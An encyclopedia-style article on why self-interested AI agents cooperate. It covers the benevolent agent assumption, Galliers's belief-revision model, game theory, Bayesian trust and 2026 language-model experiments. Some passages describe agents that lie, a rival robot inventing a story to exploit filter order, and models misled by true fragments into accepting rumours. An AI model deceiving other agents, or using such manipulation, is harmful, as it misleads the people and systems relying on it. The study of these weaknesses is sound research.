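# Cooperation and strategic communication among self-interested AI agents

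## Agents that are not built to help each other

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve its goals. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment, and each agent's actions affect the others' results. Examples include trading programs on an exchange and software assistants that schedule meetings for different people. The agents may share a designer and a purpose, or they may work for people whose wishes conflict. When those wishes conflict, no agent has a default reason to do what another asks. Whether agents cooperate depends on their goals, what they tell each other and the rules under which they interact.

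### The benevolent agent assumption

Research on these systems developed in the early 1980s under the name distributed artificial intelligence. For some years this problem rarely arose, because the agents helped whenever another agent asked. Galliers (1989) collected examples in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*. In Davis and Smith's "contract net", a program that receives a task splits it into subtasks and offers them to other programs. It uses their bids to decide who does what, but no program ever objects to the task. In Power's 1979 model of conversation, two parts of one program, John and Mary, make plans together. John announces a goal and asks for help, and Mary agrees. In his system KAMP, Appelt assumed that an agent disposed to help another adopts as its own goal whatever it knows the other intends to bring about,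 although he admitted that people seldom want everything that somebody else wants.

In 1985 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth named and dropped the benevolent agent assumption, under which agents have identical goals and carry out any task on request. There is little sense in asking why such agents cooperate, since in Rosenschein's words "they help each other because they have been designed that way". He argued that most real encounters lie somewhere between total conflict and total agreement. An automated secretary that schedules a meeting with somebody else's secretary has to protect its employer's private interests, and may need to hide information or offer a trade. Even robots with the common goal of building a space station can come into conflict when fuel runs low or parts drift away.

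Durfee, Lesser and Corkill objected in 1987 that agents with shared goals need no benevolence, because each one cooperates out of self-interest. Galliers replied that this was the old assumption "in another guise", since the agents still always cooperate. Each side is partly right. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define a common-payoff game as one in which every combination of actions gives all players the same payoff, so they only need to coordinate. Self-interest is enough in such a game, as Durfee and his colleagues held. But someone has to arrange for the agents to have the same payoffs, and two secretaries with different employers do not have them.

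### Galliers's programme

Julia Galliers, who completed her thesis at the Open University in 1988, accepted Rosenschein's criticism but proposed a different remedy. Rosenschein had looked for the best action an agent can take in a given conflict, whereas Galliers wanted agents that could end the conflict by talking.

Galliers's example is a household robot called Willie, borrowed from a paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Willie is on its way to fetch a beer for Fred when Sally shouts for help with a flood in the bathroom. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, a helpful agent takes on another's goal unless it already has a contradictory one. Fetching the beer is such a goal, so Willie does not help Sally. Galliers's version of Willie compares the alternatives, prefers helping a person in trouble to doing a chore, and drops Fred's goal. It must also judge whether Sally means what she shouts,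 because Galliers does not assume that speakers are sincere. They may lie or conceal information, and the hearer decides what to accept, which makes belief revision part of the problem.

To negotiate, such agents need to represent how they stand towards each other. Galliers defines three "postures" that an agent x can take towards an agent y over a proposition p, such as "Willie fetches the beer". She builds them from beliefs and goals, which in programs are data structures and don't imply feelings.

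Agent x is in conflict with y over p if x believes that y's belief or goal about p opposes its own, and x has a persistent goal to change y's. (An agent gives up a persistent goal only when it achieves the goal, finds it impossible or loses the reason for it.) They are also in conflict if they mutually believe that they differ and at least one has a persistent goal to change the other's belief or goal. Agent x cooperates with y over p if x recognises that y wants p, itself prefers p to not-p, and for both reasons commits itself to p for as long as y wants it. If they mutually believe that they already share the goal, only one of them needs to make its commitment depend on the other having that goal. Agent x is indifferent if it has no goal concerning y's attitude to p and no goal for p that depends on y wanting it. Galliers's formula joins these last two conditions with "or", which would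 let an agent in open conflict count as indifferent, but it is clear from her discussion that both must hold.

The important word is "prefers". A request informs x of what y wants, and x's own preferences do the rest.

Galliers tested the framework by analysing two existing dialogues, a negotiation between an electricians' union and its management and a scene from *Othello*, but she did not build a working system. In the scene, Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful. When Othello takes up that goal, he counts as cooperating with Iago, although it ruins him, because cooperation is defined by goals alone. If cooperation is to be worth having, the sense that matters is a stricter one, in which agents act for a joint outcome that every one of them prefers to the outcome they would reach without it. Othello does not cooperate in that sense.

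Galliers also held that conflict is useful. She took this from the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, who argued that open disagreement warns a group that its norms no longer fit, and that a group that suppresses disagreement misses the warning and risks a breakdown. Her argument extends to machines only by analogy, but Willie's case supports a narrower claim that is still valuable. Recognising a conflict lets agents renegotiate their plans when circumstances change, which agents that never disagree cannot do.

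### What self-interest means

An agent that judges requests by its own preferences is self-interested in the technical sense. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in their course slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, that such an agent has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on it. The definition doesn't restrict what those states are, so it covers both a program whose only goal is to get food to refugees and one that only fills its owner's bank account.

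A self-interested agent is therefore not necessarily selfish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whom Galliers quotes, gives the examples of a brother and sister and of two friendly nations. They care about each other, but that does not settle every question of when to cooperate. A self-interested agent can also be malicious, counting another's loss as a gain. One that is not malicious harms others only when the harm serves something else it wants, though the harm can still be serious.

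Irrationality is close to the opposite of self-interest, because utility theory requires a self-interested agent's preferences to be consistent. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy six axioms, some utility function represents them, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. An agent that prefers a to b, b to c and c to a violates one of these axioms, transitivity, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

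Utility differs from money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that most people would take a guaranteed payment of nearly a million over an even chance of two million or nothing. The utility scale also has no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of an agent's utilities and adding ten changes none of its preferences. Two agents that each receive a payoff of 3 are therefore not necessarily equally well off.

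This wide definition still excludes agents with a helpfulness obligation, meaning a built-in rule or trained disposition to adopt other agents' goals or answer their requests. A self-interested agent may care a great deal about Sally's safety, but it weighs her safety against its other goals, whereas an agent with a helpfulness obligation would help her just because it was asked to.

### Helpfulness as a maxim, a rule and a habit

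The mildest version of the obligation concerns conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the philosopher started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific maxims follow from this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear.

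Grice's cooperative principle requires speakers to serve the purpose of the conversation but doesn't restrict their other aims. Hearers rely heavily on speakers following it, which a speaker can exploit. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) argues that honesty in speech amounts to following the principle, and uses the story of Saint Athanasius as an example. Persecutors rowing towards him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. His answer was true, but it misled them because it gave less information than they needed.

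Formal theories of speech acts made the obligation much stronger. These theories treat an utterance as an action that a program can plan, with preconditions and effects. Kibble's *Communication Breakdown* traces them from Cohen and Perrault's 1979 paper, which assumed that asking an agent to do something is enough to make it want to. Cohen and Levesque later weakened this assumption. Under their rule, *x* acquires a persistent goal to do *a* if *x* believes that *y* wants *x* to do *a*, and *x* does not want *a* never to happen. Galliers replaced the second condition with a stronger one, that *x* must prefer doing *a* to not doing it. She added that *x* stays committed only while *x* believes that *y* made the request as a good strategy, expecting it to succeed and to lead to something in *y*'s favour. This lets *x* disregard jokes and irony, such as being told to jump in a lake by someone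 who does not expect *x* to do it.

The difficulty persisted after these theories. The 2002 version of FIPA's standard language for software agents specifies an intended effect for every type of message, but the receiver is free to ignore it. Kibble concludes that all the systems he examined rely on something outside the message, such as norms of sincerity and cooperation or a fixed protocol, to make communication succeed.

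Developers train large language models on judgements of their answers, so today's assistants tend to do what users ask. This helpfulness is a learned disposition rather than a coded rule to adopt users' goals, and only experiments can show how strong it is and in what settings it holds. It also matters whom the assistant helps, because one that bargains for its user with another person's assistant can be entirely helpful to that user and owe its counterpart nothing. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues make a similar point about honesty, which Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models names as a core aim. They argue that the social roles of AI systems are so underspecified that it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to them. A bargaining assistant is best analysed as self-interested towards its counterpart, with its user's goals as its own, unless training has made it obliging to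 everyone. Recent experiments with language-model agents bear on whether training has had that effect.

### Two games

Game theory describes an encounter by its players, the actions available to each, and the payoff, in utility, that each player gets from every combination of actions. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

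The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

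If the other player cooperates, defecting gives 4 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 instead of 0. Defecting is the best response to either move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3.

Even agents with charitable goals can face a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Suppose neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units of value, but if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

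Agents whose interests nearly align can also fail to cooperate. In another of their examples, two agents each supply half of a service at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for being the lower of the two, or 2 each for a tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Each agent gains in the same way by going one level below the other at every quality above 0, so they end up both supplying 0 and getting 2. A bonus of 4 is not small relative to a top quality of 7, but adding higher quality levels makes it arbitrarily small in proportion, and the only equilibrium is still for both agents to supply 0.

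The obstacle is different in a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The numbers below come from a game by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) calls a variant of the stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
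| Play safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Cooperation is now the best response to cooperation, since 9 beats 8, and playing safe is the best response to playing safe, since 7 beats 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both players prefer the cooperative one. But if p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 9p on average and playing safe yields 8p + 7(1 − p), which is 7 + p. Cooperating is better only when p is above 7/8, so even an agent that prefers mutual cooperation does better to play safe if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the other will.

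Both games are easy for benevolent agents, because one can ask the other to cooperate and it will. Without benevolence, a player in the prisoner's dilemma has no motive to cooperate even when it is certain the other will, whereas a player in the stag hunt has a motive but may not be sure the other will cooperate. Will self-interested agents cooperate, and in which situations? What changes when they can talk before they act, and when each agent's result depends on the other? Which designs can give an agent with no duty to help a reason to cooperate that others can rely on?

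## What rules of rational belief revision settle and what they leave open

An agent that has no duty to help others also has no duty to believe them. Whether it should cooperate may depend on what its partner is about to do, and much of its information about that comes from the partner and other agents with their own aims. Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs in response to new information, under rules of rationality. These rules can prevent some mistakes about the partner, but they do not lead rational agents to cooperate, because cooperation depends on what an agent wants as well as on what it believes.

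### The success postulate

The dominant theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it in detail. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. No real agent draws all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets the set as what the agent is committed to believing.

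Suppose a delivery robot believes that the bridge ahead is open, and that its parcel will arrive by noon if the bridge is open and late if it is closed. It therefore expects to arrive by noon. Another robot then radios that the bridge is closed. Under AGM, the first robot removes enough of its beliefs that the rest no longer imply that the bridge is open, then adds the new sentence with all its consequences. In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where K is the belief set, p is the new sentence, ÷ stands for removal and + for addition. The robot can choose whether to drop its prediction of a noon arrival or the rule that a closed bridge makes it late. Gärdenfors proposed that agents first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory value, which here means the prediction.

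Six basic postulates define this kind of revision. The revised set contains all its own logical consequences (closure) and the new sentence (success). It contains only what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together (inclusion). If the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent just adds it (vacuity). The revised set is consistent whenever the new sentence is (consistency), and logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision (extensionality).

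The Success postulate is the most controversial of the six. It requires the robot to believe that the bridge is closed no matter who sent the message or what the sender stood to gain from a detour. One can defend the postulate by reading p as information that the agent has already decided to accept, but then the theory doesn't cover the decision whether to accept it, which is the decision that matters most among self-interested agents.

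Logicians have since built the decision whether to accept a report into the rules of revision. In Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, an agent has core beliefs that are immune to revision, and it rejects any input that contradicts them. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises only by sentences in a set of credible ones, and otherwise keeps its beliefs unchanged. Selective revision lets it accept part of an input, so a robot told of a week-long closure might believe there is a closure but not that it will last a week. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends these ideas to reports that the world has changed, as opposed to reports that correct a mistake about it. But somebody still has to supply the core beliefs or the set of credible sentences, because logic alone does not determine which reports deserve belief.

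### Galliers's Increased Coherence Model

Galliers (1990), in *Belief revision and a theory of communication*, had already made acceptance a part of revision. In her account, called autonomous belief revision, agents choose whether, as well as how, to revise their beliefs, and they do not assume new evidence is true just because it has arrived. In *Autonomous belief revision and communication*, her chapter in a volume edited by Gärdenfors, she argues that agents need this autonomy because even a sincere speaker may be wrong, since no part of an open system ever has complete information about all the others.

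Galliers turned the theory into a program, the Increased Coherence Model. Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues describe the program in *Automating the librarian* and use it in a prototype that helps library users find literature. Some of an agent's beliefs follow from others. The rest are ground assumptions, and each has an endorsement, a label for the kind of source it came from. The agent gives up some beliefs more readily than others, but it treats everything it accepts as certain, so the labels are not probabilities.

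When a report comes in, the program pairs it with its negation and works out what follows from each. It then compares whole sets of beliefs, always including the existing set. It applies four filters in a fixed order to narrow the candidates, moving to the next filter only if more than one set is left.

The delivery robot from the earlier example assumes by default that the bridge is open, since it usually is. This time, a rival firm's robot tells it, hesitantly, that the bridge may be closed. The delivery robot's core beliefs, the ones that matter most to its task, are about when the parcel will arrive.

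The program first filters for consistency, keeping the largest sets that contain no contradiction and in which every belief is a ground assumption or follows from one. It discards a set that combines a closed bridge with a noon arrival. That leaves one set in which the bridge is open and the parcel arrives by noon, and another in which the bridge is closed and the parcel is late.

The program next compares the sets by connectivity, which is the number of core beliefs to which each set gives additional support, and ranks the set with the higher count first. Here each set supports one prediction about the parcel, so they tie.

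The third filter compares endorsements. Clear perception ranks highest, followed by specific facts and other agents' firm statements, which rank equally. Unclear perception comes next, then defaults and other agents' hesitant statements, which also rank equally. Values and bare hypotheses come last. The rival's hesitant message therefore has the same rank as the robot's default assumption, and the sets tie again.

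Conservation breaks the tie, because the program selects the set that has the most in common with the agent's previous beliefs. The robot therefore still believes that the bridge is open. It considered the message and rejected it, which the success postulate would not have allowed. If a bridge keeper had firmly announced the closure, the message would have outranked the default at the third filter, and the robot would have believed that the bridge was closed.

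Galliers's own example has the same structure. A car owner expects a bill from her garage. An assistant there thinks there is nothing to pay but isn't certain, and she still expects to pay, since that changes her beliefs least. Her doubt gives her a reason to ask the proprietor, who tells her firmly that there is nothing to pay, and she believes it. In this theory, agents talk partly to decide between sets of beliefs that they cannot rank on their own.

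The order of the filters can help a dishonest rival. Suppose the robot has also noticed that the ferry is unusually full and holds this as another core belief. A closed bridge would explain the full ferry, so the set with the closed bridge now supports two core beliefs against one. That set wins at the second filter, before the program checks who sent the message. This helps when the report is honest, because the robot has combined two pieces of evidence, but a rival that knows about the ferry can make up a story to fit it.

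The ranking of endorsements does not represent a speaker's motives separately either. A receiver can allow for them only by treating a confident statement as a weak one. The librarian program makes a similar adjustment for competence. In one dialogue, a user who wants documents on Greek-Turkish relations after 1974 firmly rejects the system's suggestion of a history database. The part of the program that chooses databases downgrades this objection from strong to weak because it does not treat the part that relayed the objection as knowledgeable about databases. It keeps its own view and explains that the history database can restrict a search by date. The user then weakly accepts the suggestion.

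That prototype handled only a small range of problems, and its designers considered it unacceptably slow. They also said that one of their most pressing problems was the lack of a proper account of how an agent's goals arise from its beliefs.

### Degrees of belief

AGM and the Increased Coherence Model both treat belief as all or nothing. Bayes' rule works with probabilities instead. For a hypothesis H and a report R,

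P(H | R) = P(R | H) P(H) / [P(R | H) P(H) + P(R | not-H) P(not-H)].

P(H) is the agent's degree of belief in the hypothesis before the report, P(H | R) is its degree of belief afterwards, and P(R | H) is the probability of getting that report if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the bridge is closed, and the source is right 80% of the time whether the bridge is open or closed. After a report of closure, the robot's belief is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. If the source would report a closure in any case, the report has probability 1 whether the bridge is open or closed. The robot's belief then stays at 0.5, so the report is not evidence of a closure, though it may well be true.

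Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a source that is right 80% of the time, this ratio is 4. If a robot at first gives a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, or odds of 1 to 9, a report of closure from this source moves the odds to 4 to 9, which is 31%. The robot still thinks the bridge is probably open, but a second report of closure from an independent source of the same quality would move the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. A source that is wrong 80% of the time is just as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, provided the listener knows this and believes the opposite of what it reports.

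Usually the listener does not know how reliable the source is. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the source always reports the truth and a 40% chance that it in effect tosses a coin. The source is then right 80% of the time overall, as before. If the robot gave the closure a 10% chance, the report raises that to 31%, as before, but it also lowers the chance that the source is truthful from 60% to 23%. Both changes are rational, and they mean that an agent confident in a mistake will trust an honest witness less after being corrected.

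Bayes' rule does for degrees of belief what the filters do for whole beliefs, and it also depends on information from outside the rule. It determines how much a report should change an agent's degrees of belief, given estimates of the source's reliability. When the speaker is self-interested, those estimates depend on what the speaker gains from each thing it could say, which is a problem for game theory.

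### From beliefs to choices

In *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, Parsons and Sklar study agents that accept an assertion only if they have an argument for it that withstands the available counterarguments. A listener that doubts an assertion can reject it, assert the opposite or challenge the speaker to give its grounds. Afterwards, each agent adds to its beliefs whatever the dialogue has made acceptable. Parsons and Sklar show that under certain conditions the beliefs of two such agents converge over time. This result leaves open whether agents that came to agree on everything would also cooperate.

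There is a short argument that they need not:

1. Rules of belief revision take an agent's beliefs and some new information, and determine what it should believe afterwards.
2. What it is rational for an agent to do depends on its preferences as well as its beliefs.
3. The rules of belief revision place no condition on what the agent prefers.
4. So two agents can follow the rules perfectly and hold the same beliefs, and it can still be rational for one to cooperate and for the other not to.

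The first premise describes what a revision rule is. In AGM it is a function from a belief set and a sentence to a new belief set, and it does not include actions. The second is the standard view in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists a utility function and a probability function as separate components of expected utility theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Revision changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Galliers's theory complicates the third premise a little, since an agent's goals influence how it revises its beliefs, but the argument depends only on the rules not prescribing those goals. Johanna Thoma notes that theorists often read expected utility theory as an account of taking the right means to one's ends, "whatever those ends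 may be".

Two copies of Galliers's household robot could hear Sally shout, judge her sincere, and become certain that the bathroom is flooding, yet act differently. If one prefers stopping the flood to fetching Fred's beer and the other prefers the reverse, only the first will go to help, even though neither has made a mistake about the evidence.

The argument shows that the rules of rational belief revision do not guarantee cooperation. Beliefs may still determine the outcome of a particular encounter, as Brian Skyrms observes of the stag hunt in *The Stag Hunt*.

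Let p be the probability an agent assigns to its partner cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so nothing the agent could learn about its partner's move would change its choice. In the stag hunt, the gain from cooperating is 8p − 7, which is positive when p is above the threshold of 7/8 found earlier.

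| Gain from cooperating when p is | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | −7 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Good belief revision matters a great deal in the stag hunt. An agent should cooperate only if it puts the odds that its partner will cooperate above 7 to 1. If it starts at even odds, one report that the partner intends to cooperate, from a source that is right 80% of the time, raises the odds to only 4 to 1, and the agent should still play safe. Two independent reports of that quality raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%, and it should cooperate.

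Even here, an agent's preferences determine how sure it must be that its partner will cooperate before it should cooperate too. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports experiments with several versions of the game. One multiplies the payoffs of Aumann's stag hunt by ten, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Another keeps the other payoffs the same but gives the lone cooperator 50, which lowers the threshold from 7/8 to 2/3. An agent that is 80% sure its partner will cooperate should play safe in the first version and cooperate in the second.

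The constant difference of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma comes from the payoffs chosen. In the version Charness used, defecting is better by 60 − 30p, so its advantage shrinks from 60 to 30 as p, the probability that the partner cooperates, rises from 0 to 1, but it never disappears.

A change in preferences can make cooperation rational in the first prisoner's dilemma, which no change in belief can do. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and an agent values each dollar its partner receives at half a dollar of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to the agent, exploiting a cooperator 4, cooperating with a defector 2, and mutual defection 1.5. Cooperating is better by 0.5, again for every p. This agent and one that values only its own dollars may have the same beliefs about the partner and both be rational, yet the first cooperates and the second defects.

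The calculation assumes that the agents meet once and that p is the same whichever action the agent takes. The first assumption does not hold in repeated play, and agents reject the second if they treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do.

### Whether rationality can supply the missing preference

One could object that rational revision should apply to goals too, since they are not fixed. Galliers's theory allows goals to change along with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes modified versions of AGM in which agents revise preferences, expressed as sentences of the form "p is at least as good as q".

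Many goals change with beliefs because they are means to something else, which the argument above allows for. A robot that is fetching a beer because Fred is thirsty will stop if it learns that Fred has gone out. Its preferences among outcomes stay the same, but it has learned which action serves them. A defector in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma would cooperate only if its preferences among outcomes changed. AGM-style rules for preferences specify how an agent can accommodate a new preference without contradicting itself, but not which new preference to adopt. It could adopt a preference for exploiting its partner as consistently as one for fairness. If some experience does make an agent care about its partner, that new concern explains its cooperation, while the revision rules only keep its preferences consistent.

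Another reply is that rationality demands more than coherence. Decision theory does put some conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of the money pump. An agent starts with A and would willingly swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. After both swaps, it will pay a little to get A back. It then has A again but less money, and the same trades can be repeated. This is a reason to avoid circular preferences, but selfish, generous and malicious preferences can all be free of circles. The encyclopedia calls such conditions "a minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

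Some philosophers want a fuller account of rationality, on which an agent that ignores another's interests has failed to respond to a reason. If they are right, rationality as a whole might require cooperation, though the third premise would still hold because it concerns only the rules of belief revision. The requirement to cooperate would come from a principle about ends, which needs its own defence, and designers could not count on an agent to follow that principle just because the agent handles evidence well. A more modest demand is that beliefs should fit the evidence as well as each other. That would give agents more accurate values of p, which helps in the stag hunt but makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

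Galliers gave a more practical argument for why autonomous agents would cooperate. According to Cawsey and colleagues, her theory holds that an agent with limited powers needs the cooperation of others to achieve its goals, and so must be cooperative itself. The first claim is often true, but the second holds only where others make their help depend on getting help back. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 3 or 4 if its partner cooperates and at most 1 if its partner doesn't, but it still does better by defecting.

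### How well language models revise their beliefs

All of this concerns ideal agents, whereas language models follow no explicit revision rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence given within a conversation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared models' stated beliefs after each piece of evidence in a simulated trial with those that Bayes' rule would give. Both large and small models deviated from the rule, even when instructed to follow it.

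A model can break the rule and still make sensible decisions, so it matters more whether models can tell good information from bad. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts send it overlapping reports, each covering part of the truth. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but it can find out because a false report eventually contradicts an honest one.

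The researchers compared the listeners with two simple policies, one that trusts every scout and averages their reports, and one that drops the liar as soon as its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. So the better models noticed inconsistencies and adjusted their trust without being prompted. But the scouts followed a script, and a liar that lies at a fixed rate is easier to catch than one that chooses when to lie or keeps its reports consistent with what the listener can check.

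A manipulator may be able to mislead an agent using only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) presented fourteen models with true fragments about six events discussed on Twitter. The fragments fitted a rumour but did not establish it. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours, often with too much confidence. They supplied their own connections between the fragments and then treated these as facts. The Increased Coherence Model has the same weakness, because it favours the set of beliefs that explains more before it checks their sources. Looking for contradictions does not prevent this, because all the fragments are true.

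Anthropic's second experiment tests the opposite fault, giving too little weight to what one other agent knows. It uses the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. For example, four colleagues might be choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know three points in Ann's favour and one in Ben's, and each also knows one more point for Ben that no one else knows. Each therefore knows three points for Ann and two for Ben, and prefers Ann. Together they know five points for Ben, but they will find this out only if they share what they alone know and take the others' points seriously.

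People are bad at pooling information that is divided among them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discuss shared information much more than unshared information, and that they are less likely to find the right answer when the facts are divided among members than when every member has all of them. For language models, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains why a comparison with full information is essential. If a single agent with every fact solves the task and the group does not, the failure must come from the exchange of information rather than the members' reasoning.

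Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, with groups of four agents choosing between two options in hiring, investment or property buying. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the right option in about 85% of discussions, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models and 50% for a coin toss. The agents had no opposed interests, so willingness to cooperate was not enough for a good joint decision. Cooperation itself requires more than good belief revision.

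A listener that trusts everyone a little less will do better in the experiment with the lying scout and worse in the group experiment, where a single agent reports the decisive fact against an apparent consensus. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems, and that trust has to depend on the source and the situation. In Bayesian terms, an agent needs a separate estimate of reliability for each source and each kind of claim. Anthropic also found that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus is not necessarily evidence. However, the models are not disposed to act on this knowledge unless someone reminds them.

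## Interdependent outcomes: when one agent's success depends on another's choice

The agents in each hidden-profile discussion all wanted the right answer. Self-interested agents often want different things, but each one's result may still depend on what the others choose. When it does, each agent has a reason to pay attention to the others, even if it has no obligation to them. It may also have a reason to help them, depending on who needs whom, how much their interests overlap and what each can get without the others' consent.

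### Who needs whom

In the early 1990s, researchers including Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte tried to explain why autonomous agents interact at all, without assuming that they are benevolent or share goals. *Foundations for Interaction*, by Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues, argued that such an explanation needs a theory of interdependence. In the basic relation, from *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992), agent x depends on agent y for an action if the action would achieve one of x's goals and y can perform it but x cannot.

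*Strategic Social Planning* (Miceli and Cesta, 1993) gives the example of an office where the e-mail server is down. John wants to send a message but cannot reset the server, while Carol can. John depends on Carol whether or not either of them knows it. But he acts on what he believes, so he may ask somebody who cannot help, or ask for help he does not need.

The group and its successors distinguish three kinds of dependence, a classification that Morgado and Gaspar credit to Sichman. Dependence is one-sided if John needs Carol but Carol needs nothing from him. It is mutual if both want the same thing and neither can get it without the other, as when two people have to carry a heavy table. It is reciprocal if each needs the other for a different goal, which lets them trade. For example, John may need Carol to reset the server while Carol needs John to translate a text into ancient Greek.

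*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) treats mutual dependence as the basis of true cooperation, because an agent that fails its partner also fails to reach its own goal. This holds when both contributions are indispensable and the goal is worth the effort. Even then, as in the stag hunt, an agent needs to expect its partner to do its part before it has reason to cooperate. Reciprocal dependence is less secure because neither agent cares whether the other reaches its goal, and each would gain most by receiving help without giving any.

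If any one of five colleagues can reset the server, John can turn to another when Carol refuses. But if the job needs all five, any of them can block it, so each can demand a lot in return for helping.

### How far interests coincide

Two agents can depend heavily on each other without having conflicting interests. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, describe a sales manager and a credit manager who each approve or reject an order. Each manager's own decision matters twice as much to that manager as the other's does (6 points versus 3). If the customer is reliable, both managers want two approvals. If the customer may not pay, the sales manager still wants two approvals, but the credit manager wants two rejections. The managers depend on each other to the same degree in both cases, but their interests conflict only in the second.

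The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut measured this difference in 1978 with an index of correspondence. It is +1 when the players' payoffs rise and fall together exactly, and −1 when one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. For a game with two players and two actions that looks the same from both sides, it comes to

index = (2rf + j²) / (r² + f² + j²).

Here r is how much more a player gets, on average, when it cooperates than when it does not. Likewise, f is how much more it gets when the other player cooperates, and j is how much more it gets when the two make the same choice rather than different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. So r is −1, f is 3, j is 0, and the index is −6/10, or −0.6.

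The table applies the formula to the two managers, to both games from the first section, and to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 10. For the managers, "cooperating" means making the decision the manager prefers.

| Situation | r | f | j | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, reliable customer | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs 10, 0, 11, 1 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.2 |
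| Stag hunt, payoffs 9, 0, 8, 7 | −3 | 5 | 4 | −0.28 |
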